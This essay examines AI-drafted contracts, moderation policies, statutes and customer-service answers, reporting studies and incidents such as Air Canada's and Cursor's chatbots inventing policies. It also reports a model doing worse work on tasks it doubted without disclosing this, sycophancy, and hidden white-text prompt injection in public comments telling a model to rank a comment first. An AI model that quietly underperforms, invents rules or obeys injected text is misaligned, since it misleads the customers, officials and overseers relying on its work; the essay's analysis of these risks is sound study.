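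Opposing agents' ratings of dealing with this agent were among the worst 4% in the competition. The ranking also counted these ratings, so the agent did not win overall. The best all-round agent prepared in private before each negotiation, working out its goals, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted, and it had safeguards against revealing any of this. It reached a deal 81% of the time. It was in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction, so it did well for its own side without leaving opponents unhappy.

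These agents competed for money and points in short exercises, so the competition is better evidence about bargaining than about drafting. It also didn't measure the advantage of having a stronger model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured that advantage in simulated supply-chain deals between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the seller used the stronger model, the average profit was $931 for the seller and $562 for the buyer. When the buyer used it, the seller made $680 and the buyer $824. The combined profit was almost the same in both cases ($1,493 and $1,504), so the side with the stronger model gained about $250 almost entirely at the other side's expense.

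*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) applies the same concern to shopping. A consumer might negotiate with a small model that runs on a phone, while a large merchant uses a powerful one in the cloud. The loss on each purchase could be small, but it would recur for everyone with the weaker model. Every clause in the resulting contract could look fair, so the doctrine of unconscionability would help little. People with expensive lawyers have long had this kind of advantage, but rarely in small purchases.

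### When the policy is the instruction

Some online platforms have gone further than most contract drafters and now write rules directly for a machine to apply. For years, platforms trained moderation software on large numbers of posts that people had labelled as allowed or forbidden, and the software learned to imitate the labels without being given the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, in which the platform puts the policy and a post into a language model's prompt and the model decides whether the post breaks the policy. When the platform edits the policy, the change applies from the model's next decision.

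OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that anyone can download and use to judge content against a written policy. The model returns a decision along with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could give it one on fake reviews. Users accepted the platform's terms when they opened an account, but they may never see the version of the policy that the model reads.

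OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to improve a content policy. Experts write a first version and label a small set of example posts. GPT‑4 then uses the policy to label the same posts without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, look for ambiguities in the policy that could explain the difference, and clarify them. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said the procedure cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

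For example, a neighbourhood forum might begin with the rule "Do not harass other members" and 100 labelled posts. Say the model agrees with the experts on 80 of them. In one of the other 20, a member keeps asking a plumber for a refund. The model labels this as harassment, but the experts would allow it. So the experts define harassment as three or more unwanted messages to the same person within 24 hours, except about a commercial dispute. After several such changes, the model agrees with them on 92 posts. But the rule now fills a page that most members will never read, although they could easily remember the original sentence. A single vicious message also no longer breaks the rule, because none of the 100 posts contained one.

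Some of these revisions improve the policy, since a phrase that confuses the model may confuse members too. Without the test, the experts might have discovered the problem only after an unfair ban. But the model's stated reasons don't reliably show what needs fixing. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. An expert who believes such an explanation may rewrite a sentence that caused no trouble.

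In the same report, OpenAI tested how often the model applied policies as experts would. It gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the experts on all of them. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was correct 46.3% of the time, slightly better than the much bigger GPT-5-thinking at 43.2%. The test is strict, since 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies and the errors were independent. OpenAI also found that software trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reads the policy.

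### Small changes in wording

In 2023 OpenAI listed models' sensitivity to fine differences in wording as an advantage, because this lets platforms adjust rules precisely. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, tested whether a model also responds to differences that should not matter. They worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 real playlist requests, using categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. They then gave GPT-4o-mini versions of the same policy that had different punctuation, used bullet points, or were shorter, longer or easier for human annotators to read.

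The prompt with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the long-winded one was the least. The most worrying result was that the concise version and the one with altered punctuation were both right about 79% of the time but made different decisions about some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each wrong about 21 posts in 100 could disagree on as many as 42 of them. A platform that compared only overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either version, but its choice would determine whether some users' posts stayed up.

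An editor can tidy up a policy's punctuation without a vote and may not realise that this will change who gets blocked. Palla and colleagues recommend testing each policy in several formats before using it. They also propose keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the text and the reason for it.

### Rules that suit the machine

Palla and colleagues worry more broadly that platforms will come to prefer rules a model can apply easily. "Don't mock people for their grief" is harder to apply than "No more than three links per post" because it depends on tone and on who is speaking, but it may matter far more to the people in a bereavement group. If the model keeps getting the grief rule wrong, the platform can improve the model's score by replacing the rule with a list of banned phrases. Palla and colleagues compare this to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s,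 whose standard guidelines pushed local stations towards mainstream norms.

Human moderation had the same tendency. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that large platforms mostly don't let frontline moderators use discretion, because thousands of reviewers have to reach the same answer. The platforms' policies were already meant to be "black and white codes", full of exact definitions and exceptions. Some of these researchers work for Zentropi, which makes the moderation model described in the paper, but the point is still a good one. Big platforms rarely offered moderation by a wise person who knew the community, so comparing AI moderation with that ideal doesn't show what AI has changed on those platforms.

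The newer method can lose the feedback that human reviewers provided, though. Palla and colleagues describe how annotators tested draft policies on hypothetical cases and reported what was unclear or didn't work. A person who has to apply a senseless rule 200 times a day is likely to complain, but a model will keep applying it unless someone has set up a way to catch the problem.

Smaller communities have more to lose, since their volunteer moderators often know the members. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, expect that these communities may reword their rules to prevent the AI from misreading them, and that moderators may keep the prompt secret so that nobody can work around it. Volunteers who no longer handle cases would also lose touch with what members find acceptable. If the community's rules conflicted with the instructions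 of the company that built the model, the company's instructions would take priority. These predictions are not based on data, but they follow plausibly from how the systems work. Neumann and colleagues would limit AI to assisting human decisions.

### When AI drafts the platform's policy

In OpenAI's 2023 procedure, people still wrote the policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, had a model write one from a single sentence defining the subject. Their system searches the web, turns what it finds into short rules, merges duplicates, and looks for gaps to search next. When two rules conflict, it keeps the one with more or better sources. For rules, this method tends to favor the most common policy on the web, though it is a reasonable way to settle a fact.

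Wu and colleagues tested the drafts on advertisements. They took a private policy written by experts, replaced one section at a time with a draft, and measured how well a moderating model then identified ads that broke the policy. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model catches more of the bad ads and wrongly flags fewer good ones.

| Section given to the moderating model | Misrepresentation | Finance claims | Exploitative ads | Offensive ads |
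|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| AI draft | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Expert draft | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 |

Although the AI draft was developed from one sentence, it came close to the experts' draft on misrepresentation and exploitative ads. It did much worse on financial claims, where the right answer depended on the company's own standards for disclaimers, which could not be found through web searches.

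These scores measure how well a policy guides one model towards labels that a company has already chosen. A policy could score well but still be hard for people to understand, and advertisers need to understand it to know in advance whether an ad is acceptable.

Some developers may use a ready-made policy instead of drafting their own. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers policies, written as prompts, on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Organisations such as Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's media, helped with the work, and a two-person company could hardly produce anything as careful. But if hundreds of apps copy the same text, all of them will apply the same line between fitness advice and a harmful ideal, and any mistake in it will affect teenagers on every one. OpenAI calls the policies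 a starting point and urges developers to adapt them.

*Case as Judge* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of wording by taking the policy text out of the decision. Its system compares each new post with a library of labeled past cases. Every case that is similar enough counts as a vote, and the platform changes its policy by changing the labels. Small edits to a policy's wording therefore cannot change the outcome. But users would need some other way to learn what is allowed, because a library of cases is hard to read before posting.

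### Staff handbooks and codes of conduct

A manager who needs a remote work policy can get a two-page draft from a chatbot within a minute. The draft might set core hours, require a private workspace and let the company monitor its laptops, even if the manager mentioned none of these. Human resources staff or a lawyer may check it, or the manager may upload it to the company's intranet without review. Employees typically click to confirm that they have read it. Unless they have a union or a works council, they probably had no chance to negotiate the policy.

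The main danger is that the employer adopts commitments or prohibitions without noticing them. A model might include a promise of a written warning before any dismissal because many handbooks do. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a manual's promise to dismiss staff only for good cause can bind the employer, unless the manual contains a prominent disclaimer. A draft could also forbid employees to discuss their pay. US federal law protects the right of most private-sector workers to discuss it, but some would obey the ban anyway.

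The weak result on financial ads suggests another problem. Much of what a handbook should contain is specific to one workplace, such as how the night shift swaps hours or what managers agreed with the staff last year. A general model lacks this information unless someone supplies it, and its draft will look complete without it. Still, a café owner with six employees might otherwise copy a handbook from another company's website or have none, and a chatbot can at least prompt the owner for the state the café is in.

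### Chatbots that invent a policy

Customer service chatbots have also told customers about rules that their companies never made. Nobody asked for, reviewed or adopted these rules, but customers have little reason to doubt an answer given in the company's name.

The best-known legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page of the website explaining that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied within a week and spent months trying to get a partial refund.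 An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when a business carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

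Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages covered the difference between what the tribunal said Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, so Moffatt got roughly the amount due under the invented policy. The tribunal did not make that policy binding for other passengers. It also mistakenly used a total of $1,630.36 for two tickets whose listed prices add up to $1,640.36, which left Moffatt $10 short.

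The decision does not establish whether the chatbot was a language model. There is no such doubt in the case of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere. In April 2025, its users found that switching between computers logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who asked about this got an e-mail from "Sam", who said the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the e-mail said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Users cancelled their subscriptions as the story spread, and cofounder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was looking into a bug that logged people out.

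Moffatt bore the cost for more than a year before the tribunal made Air Canada pay. Cursor's users lost working time to the logouts, and the company lost subscribers. Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer money, so the error came to light as soon as Moffatt tried to collect. Cursor's invented rule instead restricted what customers could do, and a programmer who believed the e-mail might have bought a second subscription or stopped using a second computer without complaining. The mistake became public because users compared their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News. Customers without such forums may follow an invented restriction for a long time, and the company may never learn that it exists.

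## What errors do AI-drafted rules contain?

The chatbots at Air Canada and Cursor invented whole policies. When officials or lawyers use a model to draft a rule, the mistakes are usually smaller and appear in a text that is mostly sound. The table shows the six main kinds, with an example of each from an imaginary law on delivery robots.

| Error | Example | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The preamble cites a study of robot collisions that nobody wrote. | The model completes a citation in the usual form without looking anything up. |
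| Wrong or outdated cross-reference | A clause requires "insurance under section 12", but section 12 is about parking. | The model predicts a likely number or repeats one from an older version of the law, or a later edit renumbers the sections. |
| Term used against its definition | The law defines "operator" as the company, but a later clause requires the operator to have good eyesight. | The model falls back on the word's everyday meaning. |
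| Missing mandatory text | A proposed US regulation omits its legal authority, which the Administrative Procedure Act requires. | The prompt doesn't mention the requirement, and many similar texts lack it. |
| Conflict with other law | A town limits the robots' hours, although state law forbids towns to do so. | The model has only the draft to work from, or copies a clause that suits another legal system. |
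| Gap that shows only in use | Draft B treats a robot as a pedestrian that must give way to all other pedestrians, so two robots that meet must each wait for the other. | The model writes text that resembles a rule, and nobody tries it on cases. |

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer can look up an invented study, but a missing clause leaves nothing to look up, and the paper argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work. This slightly overstates the problem for rules, because drafters know many of the required parts in advance and can use a checklist, although a checklist won't include an exception that nobody thought of.

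### Invented evidence

In October 2024 Alaska's education department published a draft resolution calling for a model policy on phones in schools. Four of its six citations were to studies that do not exist, according to Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024). The citations named real journals, but the link for a supposed study of phone bans led to an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

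The department's spokesperson, Bryan Zadalis, first called the false sources "placeholders". Zadalis, who had written the resolution, later explained that the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had put it into a generative AI tool to look for more sources. So the department had written its claims before it looked for this evidence. People also do this without AI, but a model may invent a suitable study where a library search would find none.

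Bishop said she had noticed the error and sent the board correct citations before it adopted the resolution. But the corrected text still cited a fictitious 2019 study for the claim that pupils in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and better results. The new link led to a real study of mental health that did not cover academic results. This kind of error is harder to catch than a nonexistent article because someone has to read the study. Bishop saw no discernible harm, and the resolution would have given the department the same instruction without any citations, but the board voted on a text whose stated reasons were partly false.

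South Africa's government took a similar mistake more seriously. In March 2026 its Cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI for public comment. The news site News24 then found that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. Journal editors confirmed that they had never published the articles. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy. He thought the most plausible explanation was that the department had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A quick check might have missed the problem. If six of the 67 references were false, someone who checked five at random would have had a 62% chance of finding nothing wrong.

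Other official documents have also cited invented evidence. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies with real researchers' names in a health report for a Canadian province, and *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (Techdirt, 2026) covers the US health department's citations. These cases don't show how common invented evidence is, because the public hears only about the ones somebody caught. They may also make it look more common than the other errors, because a journalist can prove in minutes that a study doesn't exist, without the legal training needed to find a misused definition.

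### Sound arguments with wrong details

A model can also get the general argument right and the details wrong. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested this on 15 Romanian legislative proposals, each with an official statement of reasons. They gave six models a description of each proposal's changes and asked for the statement that most likely accompanied it, five times per proposal. Another language model then scored the resulting 450 statements against the official ones from 1 to 5.

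| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the official arguments | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every model did worse on facts than on arguments. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest overall score but made up article numbers, gave wrong dates and referred to institutions incorrectly. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because people are less likely to check a statement that has the right structure and vocabulary.

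The models did best on proposals that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, with an average closeness of 4.53. They did worst on unusual political proposals, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution (3.93). Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk for legislators, more than a steady political bias, is confabulation, or hallucination, on subjects that the training data covers thinly. Many countries have justified the same EU directives in similar terms, but the training data may contain nothing about why a Romanian politician wants to fund one institution. Fourie and colleagues make the general point that what is absent from the training data is largely absent from a model's output.

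This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine the training data or try similar proposals in English. They also didn't compare the models with people, and a Romanian lawyer might have done no better at inferring a politician's reasons from the text of an amendment. The prompt asked for the most likely reasons, which encouraged guessing. The researchers didn't score the statements for political slant either, so it's hard to say that bias matters less. The scores are also rough, because the judging model never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer statements, and the top three models wrote about two to three times as much as the others.

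Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about AI-written justifications. An official who asks a model why a bill is needed will get reasons, even if nobody in the government had them in mind.

AI models can get legal references wrong even when they search for sources. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models wrote judgments for the qualifying exam of a Polish appeal board. Unlike human candidates, who had to rely on memory, the models had access to many precedents, but they still cited statutes that do not exist and applied real provisions to irrelevant points.

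### Missing text

Some of the most detailed numbers on omissions come from documents that companies send to a regulator, so they are only indirect evidence about rules. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoIND, a tool built on GPT-4-turbo that summarises laboratory and animal studies for companies seeking permission to try a new drug on people. The test used two applications that the drug company Takeda had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, with about 30,000 pages of source reports between them. AutoIND wrote the first drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, and Takeda's writers estimated that each would have taken about 100 hours by hand.

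One experienced writer scored the drafts above 89% for correctness in every section, but scored the toxicology sections only 32% for completeness in one application and 59% in the other. About a third of the summaries lacked essential details of how a study worked, such as the number of animals in each group. The tool always left out the dose formulation analysis, a mandatory check that the animals received the intended dose. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones, which must have made the omission harder to notice.

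Eser and colleagues' report of no "critical regulatory errors" is hard to accept on the paper's own definition. They had defined such errors in advance and given two examples. One was the omission of this same analysis. The other was a mistake about the highest dose that causes no harm, and the tool made mistakes of that kind when it assigned such doses to test-tube studies. Takeda and the company that makes AutoIND paid for the study, and their employees carried it out.

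An omission that happens every time is easy to fix, because software can reject any draft that lacks a required section. *In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment with a more flexible version, in which a model compares a text with a list of requirements, asks the user for whatever is missing and adds it. A ministry could require a start date, a penalty and a statement of legal authority in the same way. The check would not show whether the penalty is reasonable.

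People can also forget to put something on the list. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafted constitutional provisions for AI agents, and the drafts barely considered humans. Most of the provisions that did came from two of the models. The paper still describes the drafts as promising raw material for human drafters, and suggests combining models so that one can cover what another misses. The study is close to a test of statutory drafting but gives no error rate, and there seems to be no 2026 benchmark that scores models on complete statutes.

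### Conflicts and gaps

A drafter has to know existing law to avoid conflicts with it. A contract clause that is routine in New York may be void in Mumbai. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) cites an earlier finding that AI-drafted contracts were formulaic, and that some were incomplete or contained clauses that did not apply in the relevant legal system.

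Models can also search for conflicts, though their results need checking. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used one to look for contradictions, vague terms and circular references in Greek legislation. After inspecting the output, the researchers expect it to miss circular references that run through two separate documents, because the two together are too long for the model to process at once. They also expect false alarms, such as when an article that only delays the start of a rule looks like an exception that contradicts it. They have not yet measured how often either error happens.

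A rule that makes two robots each wait for the other contains a different kind of error. Its wording is correct, it cites nothing, and it need not conflict with any other law. To find the error, someone has to picture two robots meeting on a narrow pavement. Human drafters often miss such cases, but one who has watched the robots at work might think of this one. A model might also find it if asked to list situations and apply the rule to each.

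### How human drafters compare

In 2025 the research project LegalBenchmarks.ai gave the same 30 contract-drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and a group of in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. A draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. According to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), 56.7% of the lawyers' drafts and 57% of the AI tools' drafts were reliable. Individual tools scored from 44% to 73.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the best lawyer scored 70%.

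The best tool and the best lawyer differed by one task out of 30. The study assessed 450 drafts, and if every tool did every task, only 60 came from lawyers. Models also did some of the grading. HumanSignal, which supplied the grading platform, says they handled the clear cases while human experts handled the difficult ones. So the study is decent evidence that good models were about as reliable as lawyers at routine contracts in 2025, but weak evidence that they were better.

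The AI tools and the lawyers made different mistakes. In a task that called for a 10% penalty, every tool got the number right, but one lawyer typed 9%. In another, some of the company details were in a screenshot, and only a human lawyer extracted them all. The lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions. On the tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts and general tools in 55%. The lawyers gave none, perhaps because they would normally raise such points in a conversation with the client.

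A statute is harder to draft than most of these contracts because it has to fit with every other law in force. TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026) quotes a former head of the House of Representatives' drafting office, who expects AI to miss the nuances. According to the post, however, the same nuances tripped up congressional staff long before generative AI, and Congress now relies less on people with long experience of one area of law. News From The States notes that state legislators have long copied bills from other states. A copied bill can bring in the wrong definitions and section numbers, as a model's draft can.

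But human drafters rarely invent a study, with authors, a title and a journal. A model's false citation also looks like all its other citations, without the signs of haste that often accompany a tired lawyer's mistakes. Drafting with AI can also shift work to someone else. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, one adviser to the House drafting office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch.

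### Which errors should become rarer

Most of these measurements come from models from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much more capable. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models can complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Errors are easier to notice in software than in law, because a faulty program will often crash or fail a test, while a wrong cross-reference in a statute has no visible effect until somebody relies on it.

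Some of the best models also still guess when they should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions. Of the questions each model fails to answer correctly, it measures the share that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. That share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, in results that accompanied the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

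These percentages are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers. A model that answers only 45 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest gives about two. The less knowledgeable model would be safer to ask for citations, although it would leave more blanks for a person to fill. Knowledge and restraint don't always go together. Artificial Analysis found that only Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on factual accuracy.

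Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate of guessing from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions in October, so the later figure of 59% does not necessarily mean that the problem got worse.

Invented studies and nonexistent section numbers should decline the most. Software can check whether an article or section exists before anyone reads the draft. Retrieval, in which the model looks up sources before it writes, also gives it real ones to cite. But retrieval can replace an invented source with a real one that doesn't support the claim, as happened in Alaska's correction. It can also distract the model. The law firm Allens found that GPT-4o answered questions about Australian law better overall with web search, but search results seemed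 to make some answers worse.

Misused terms and contradictions should become rarer too, if drafters use tools that detect them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) uses a model to help translate parts of the US tax code into formal logic, so that a program can test them for inconsistencies. The paper proposes giving legislative drafters this feedback as they write. If the translation was correct, the program would find any contradiction in the text every time.

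Confabulated reasons are harder to prevent. Retrieval helps only if the ministry has written down why it wants the law. Better models should also detect more of the gaps that appear only when a rule is applied, but someone still has to decide how to fill them, such as by choosing which of the two robots should wait.

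## Whose values end up in a rule that an AI drafts?

When two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement, a rule could make the heavier one wait, or the one going downhill, or the one whose owner pays less for its permit. Each option suits some people better than others, and none is an error. If an official asks a model to draft the rule, the model's choice will depend on the text it learned from, its developer's later training and instructions, the official's prompt, and the documents it reads while drafting. People influence the rule through each of these, usually without having robots in mind.

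### Training text and the developer's choices

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* points out that how people have written about a policy problem may shape what a model writes about it. Past writing about delivery robots includes statutes that the manufacturers lobbied for and the companies' own publicity, and probably much less by blind pedestrians. A draft could therefore favour the industry even if nobody at the ministry or the AI company wanted it to. Some apparent bias may just be ignorance, though, because models also confabulate on subjects that their training data covers thinly, as Lucau and Voicu found with Romanian bills.

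Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, and this can change whose views it reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which was not trained on human feedback, scored 0.773 for conservatives and 0.774 for liberals. The later text-davinci-003, which was, matched both groups less well, scoring 0.683 and 0.721, and the drop was larger for conservatives.

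Across the models, human feedback moved the answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. It could also remove disagreement. In text-davinci-003's answers, for example, Joe Biden's approval rating was above 99%. None of the nine models represented people over 65 well, although rules about vehicles on pavements particularly affect that group. These models are obsolete, but developers still use human feedback, so the views of the people who give it may still influence newer models.

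Developers also write standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the software puts before every conversation and users rarely see. An agency can add its own. Ascher suggests using these instructions to make a model raise counterarguments and flag contested claims. A developer or agency could also use them to make the model favor voluntary standards over fines, and someone who read only the finished draft would not know. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks it had ethical doubts about and did not disclose this. The same could happen when a model drafts a rule, but that is only an inference.

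### The official's prompt

Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Over a long conversation, they may also start to treat a user's remarks as established facts, according to Ascher. If an official mentions early on that robots are safer than vans, the claim may appear in the draft's preamble an hour later with no supporting evidence.

Changing a single word in a question can change a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions about contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and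 in 4.2% for three closed ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, though some of that may be agreement with the assumption itself. When the researchers described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards the user's side.

An official who calls the robots "obstructions" may therefore get a stricter draft than a colleague who calls them "couriers", even if both want the same rule. Drafters should follow their instructions, and a human lawyer would pick up on the same hints, but a lawyer who knows the official's mood might also ask whether the official meant the wording. The greater danger is that officials take the draft as independent support for a view that came from their own prompt. Ascher recommends that anyone reviewing a draft also see the prompts, which would make this mistake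 much easier to notice.

### Comments written for the machine

A model can also read statutes, studies and public comments before it writes, and whoever supplies those documents gains some influence over the rule. A robot company can pay for a 200-page analysis, while a pensioner who has tripped over a robot may send three sentences. Agencies had this problem long before AI, and a model that reads every comment in full may take better account of the pensioner's comment than a tired official would.

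But people who know that a model sorts the comments can tailor theirs to it. They could copy the agency's own description of a significant comment. They could also add white text, invisible to a human clerk on a white page, that instructs the model to rank their comment first. Such a hidden instruction would be prompt injection, which worked in the negotiation competition. A trick that worked on one agency's model could also work at every other agency that used the same model.

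An agency can remove hidden text from a comment before the model reads it, but it can't filter out persuasive writing. A lobbyist could test 50 versions of a comment on the same commercial model the agency uses and submit the one that produced the most favourable summary.

### What current models write about policy

Few officials ask a model for its opinion, so a questionnaire is a poor guide to what the model will put in a draft. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested models' writing instead, combining 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues. Each of the eight models tested in late 2024 showed a consistent stance on at least 70% of the issues, even when the request was neutral. GPT-4o-mini was consistently one-sided on 111 of the 212. On 20 issues for which the researchers had data on voters, all the models' stances were closer to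 the views of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) repeated this with six newer models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They sent each model nearly 25,000 requests in Swedish for policy briefs, speeches, letters and similar texts on 107 proposals. When the request was neutral, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 proposals and mostly one-sided texts on seven. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote mostly one-sided texts in favor of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 38.

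No model mostly opposed any proposal. The wording may partly explain this, since one of the "neutral" requests was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive answer. Asking for a draft rule invites support in a similar way. An official who asks an AI for a licensing scheme will probably get one, whereas a sceptical colleague might have asked whether the town needs it.

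All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it scored 1.2 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged about zero. It scored −0.5 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.8. Another language model assigned these scores, and the planned check by human coders is not complete.

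When a request did name a side, the models usually took it, arguing in favour 83% to 93% of the time when told to and against 97% to 99% of the time. So a ministry that states its policy clearly will mostly get that policy. The model's own tendencies matter more for whatever the ministry leaves unspecified, which is much of the content when the prompt asks for a whole regulation.

Balance is also less useful in a rule than in an essay, because a statute has to set one speed limit, while an essay can give the arguments for both 6 and 12 miles per hour. OpenAI's model might well present both sides if asked about speed limits, then write one of the limits into a draft statute without comment.

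### A lean that depends on the task

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares AI models' answers to general policy questions with their votes on real Swiss proposals. On a questionnaire for parliamentary candidates, 66 models tended to agree most with the left. Eight leading models then voted on 48 federal referendums from 2021 to 2026, using short official summaries, and most of them moved to the centre. These models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

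Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has costs. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums and Mistral on only eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But in the Swedish study, a slightly different version of Grok was the model most likely to write one-sided support. The form of the request seems to have mattered more than any fixed attitude towards change.

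The size of the shift is uncertain, because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two. But other studies also find that the task matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models vote on 1,221 measures as if they were members of the US House of Representatives, and found that their positions covered nearly the whole gap between the two parties. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and found that most leaned left and libertarian on average, but that the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected the result.

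Sycophancy also affects measurements of political bias. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied only what they told six models about the person asking. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person they expect to be testing them. A "left-wing" score on such a test is therefore a poor reason to expect a model to draft left-wing regulations.

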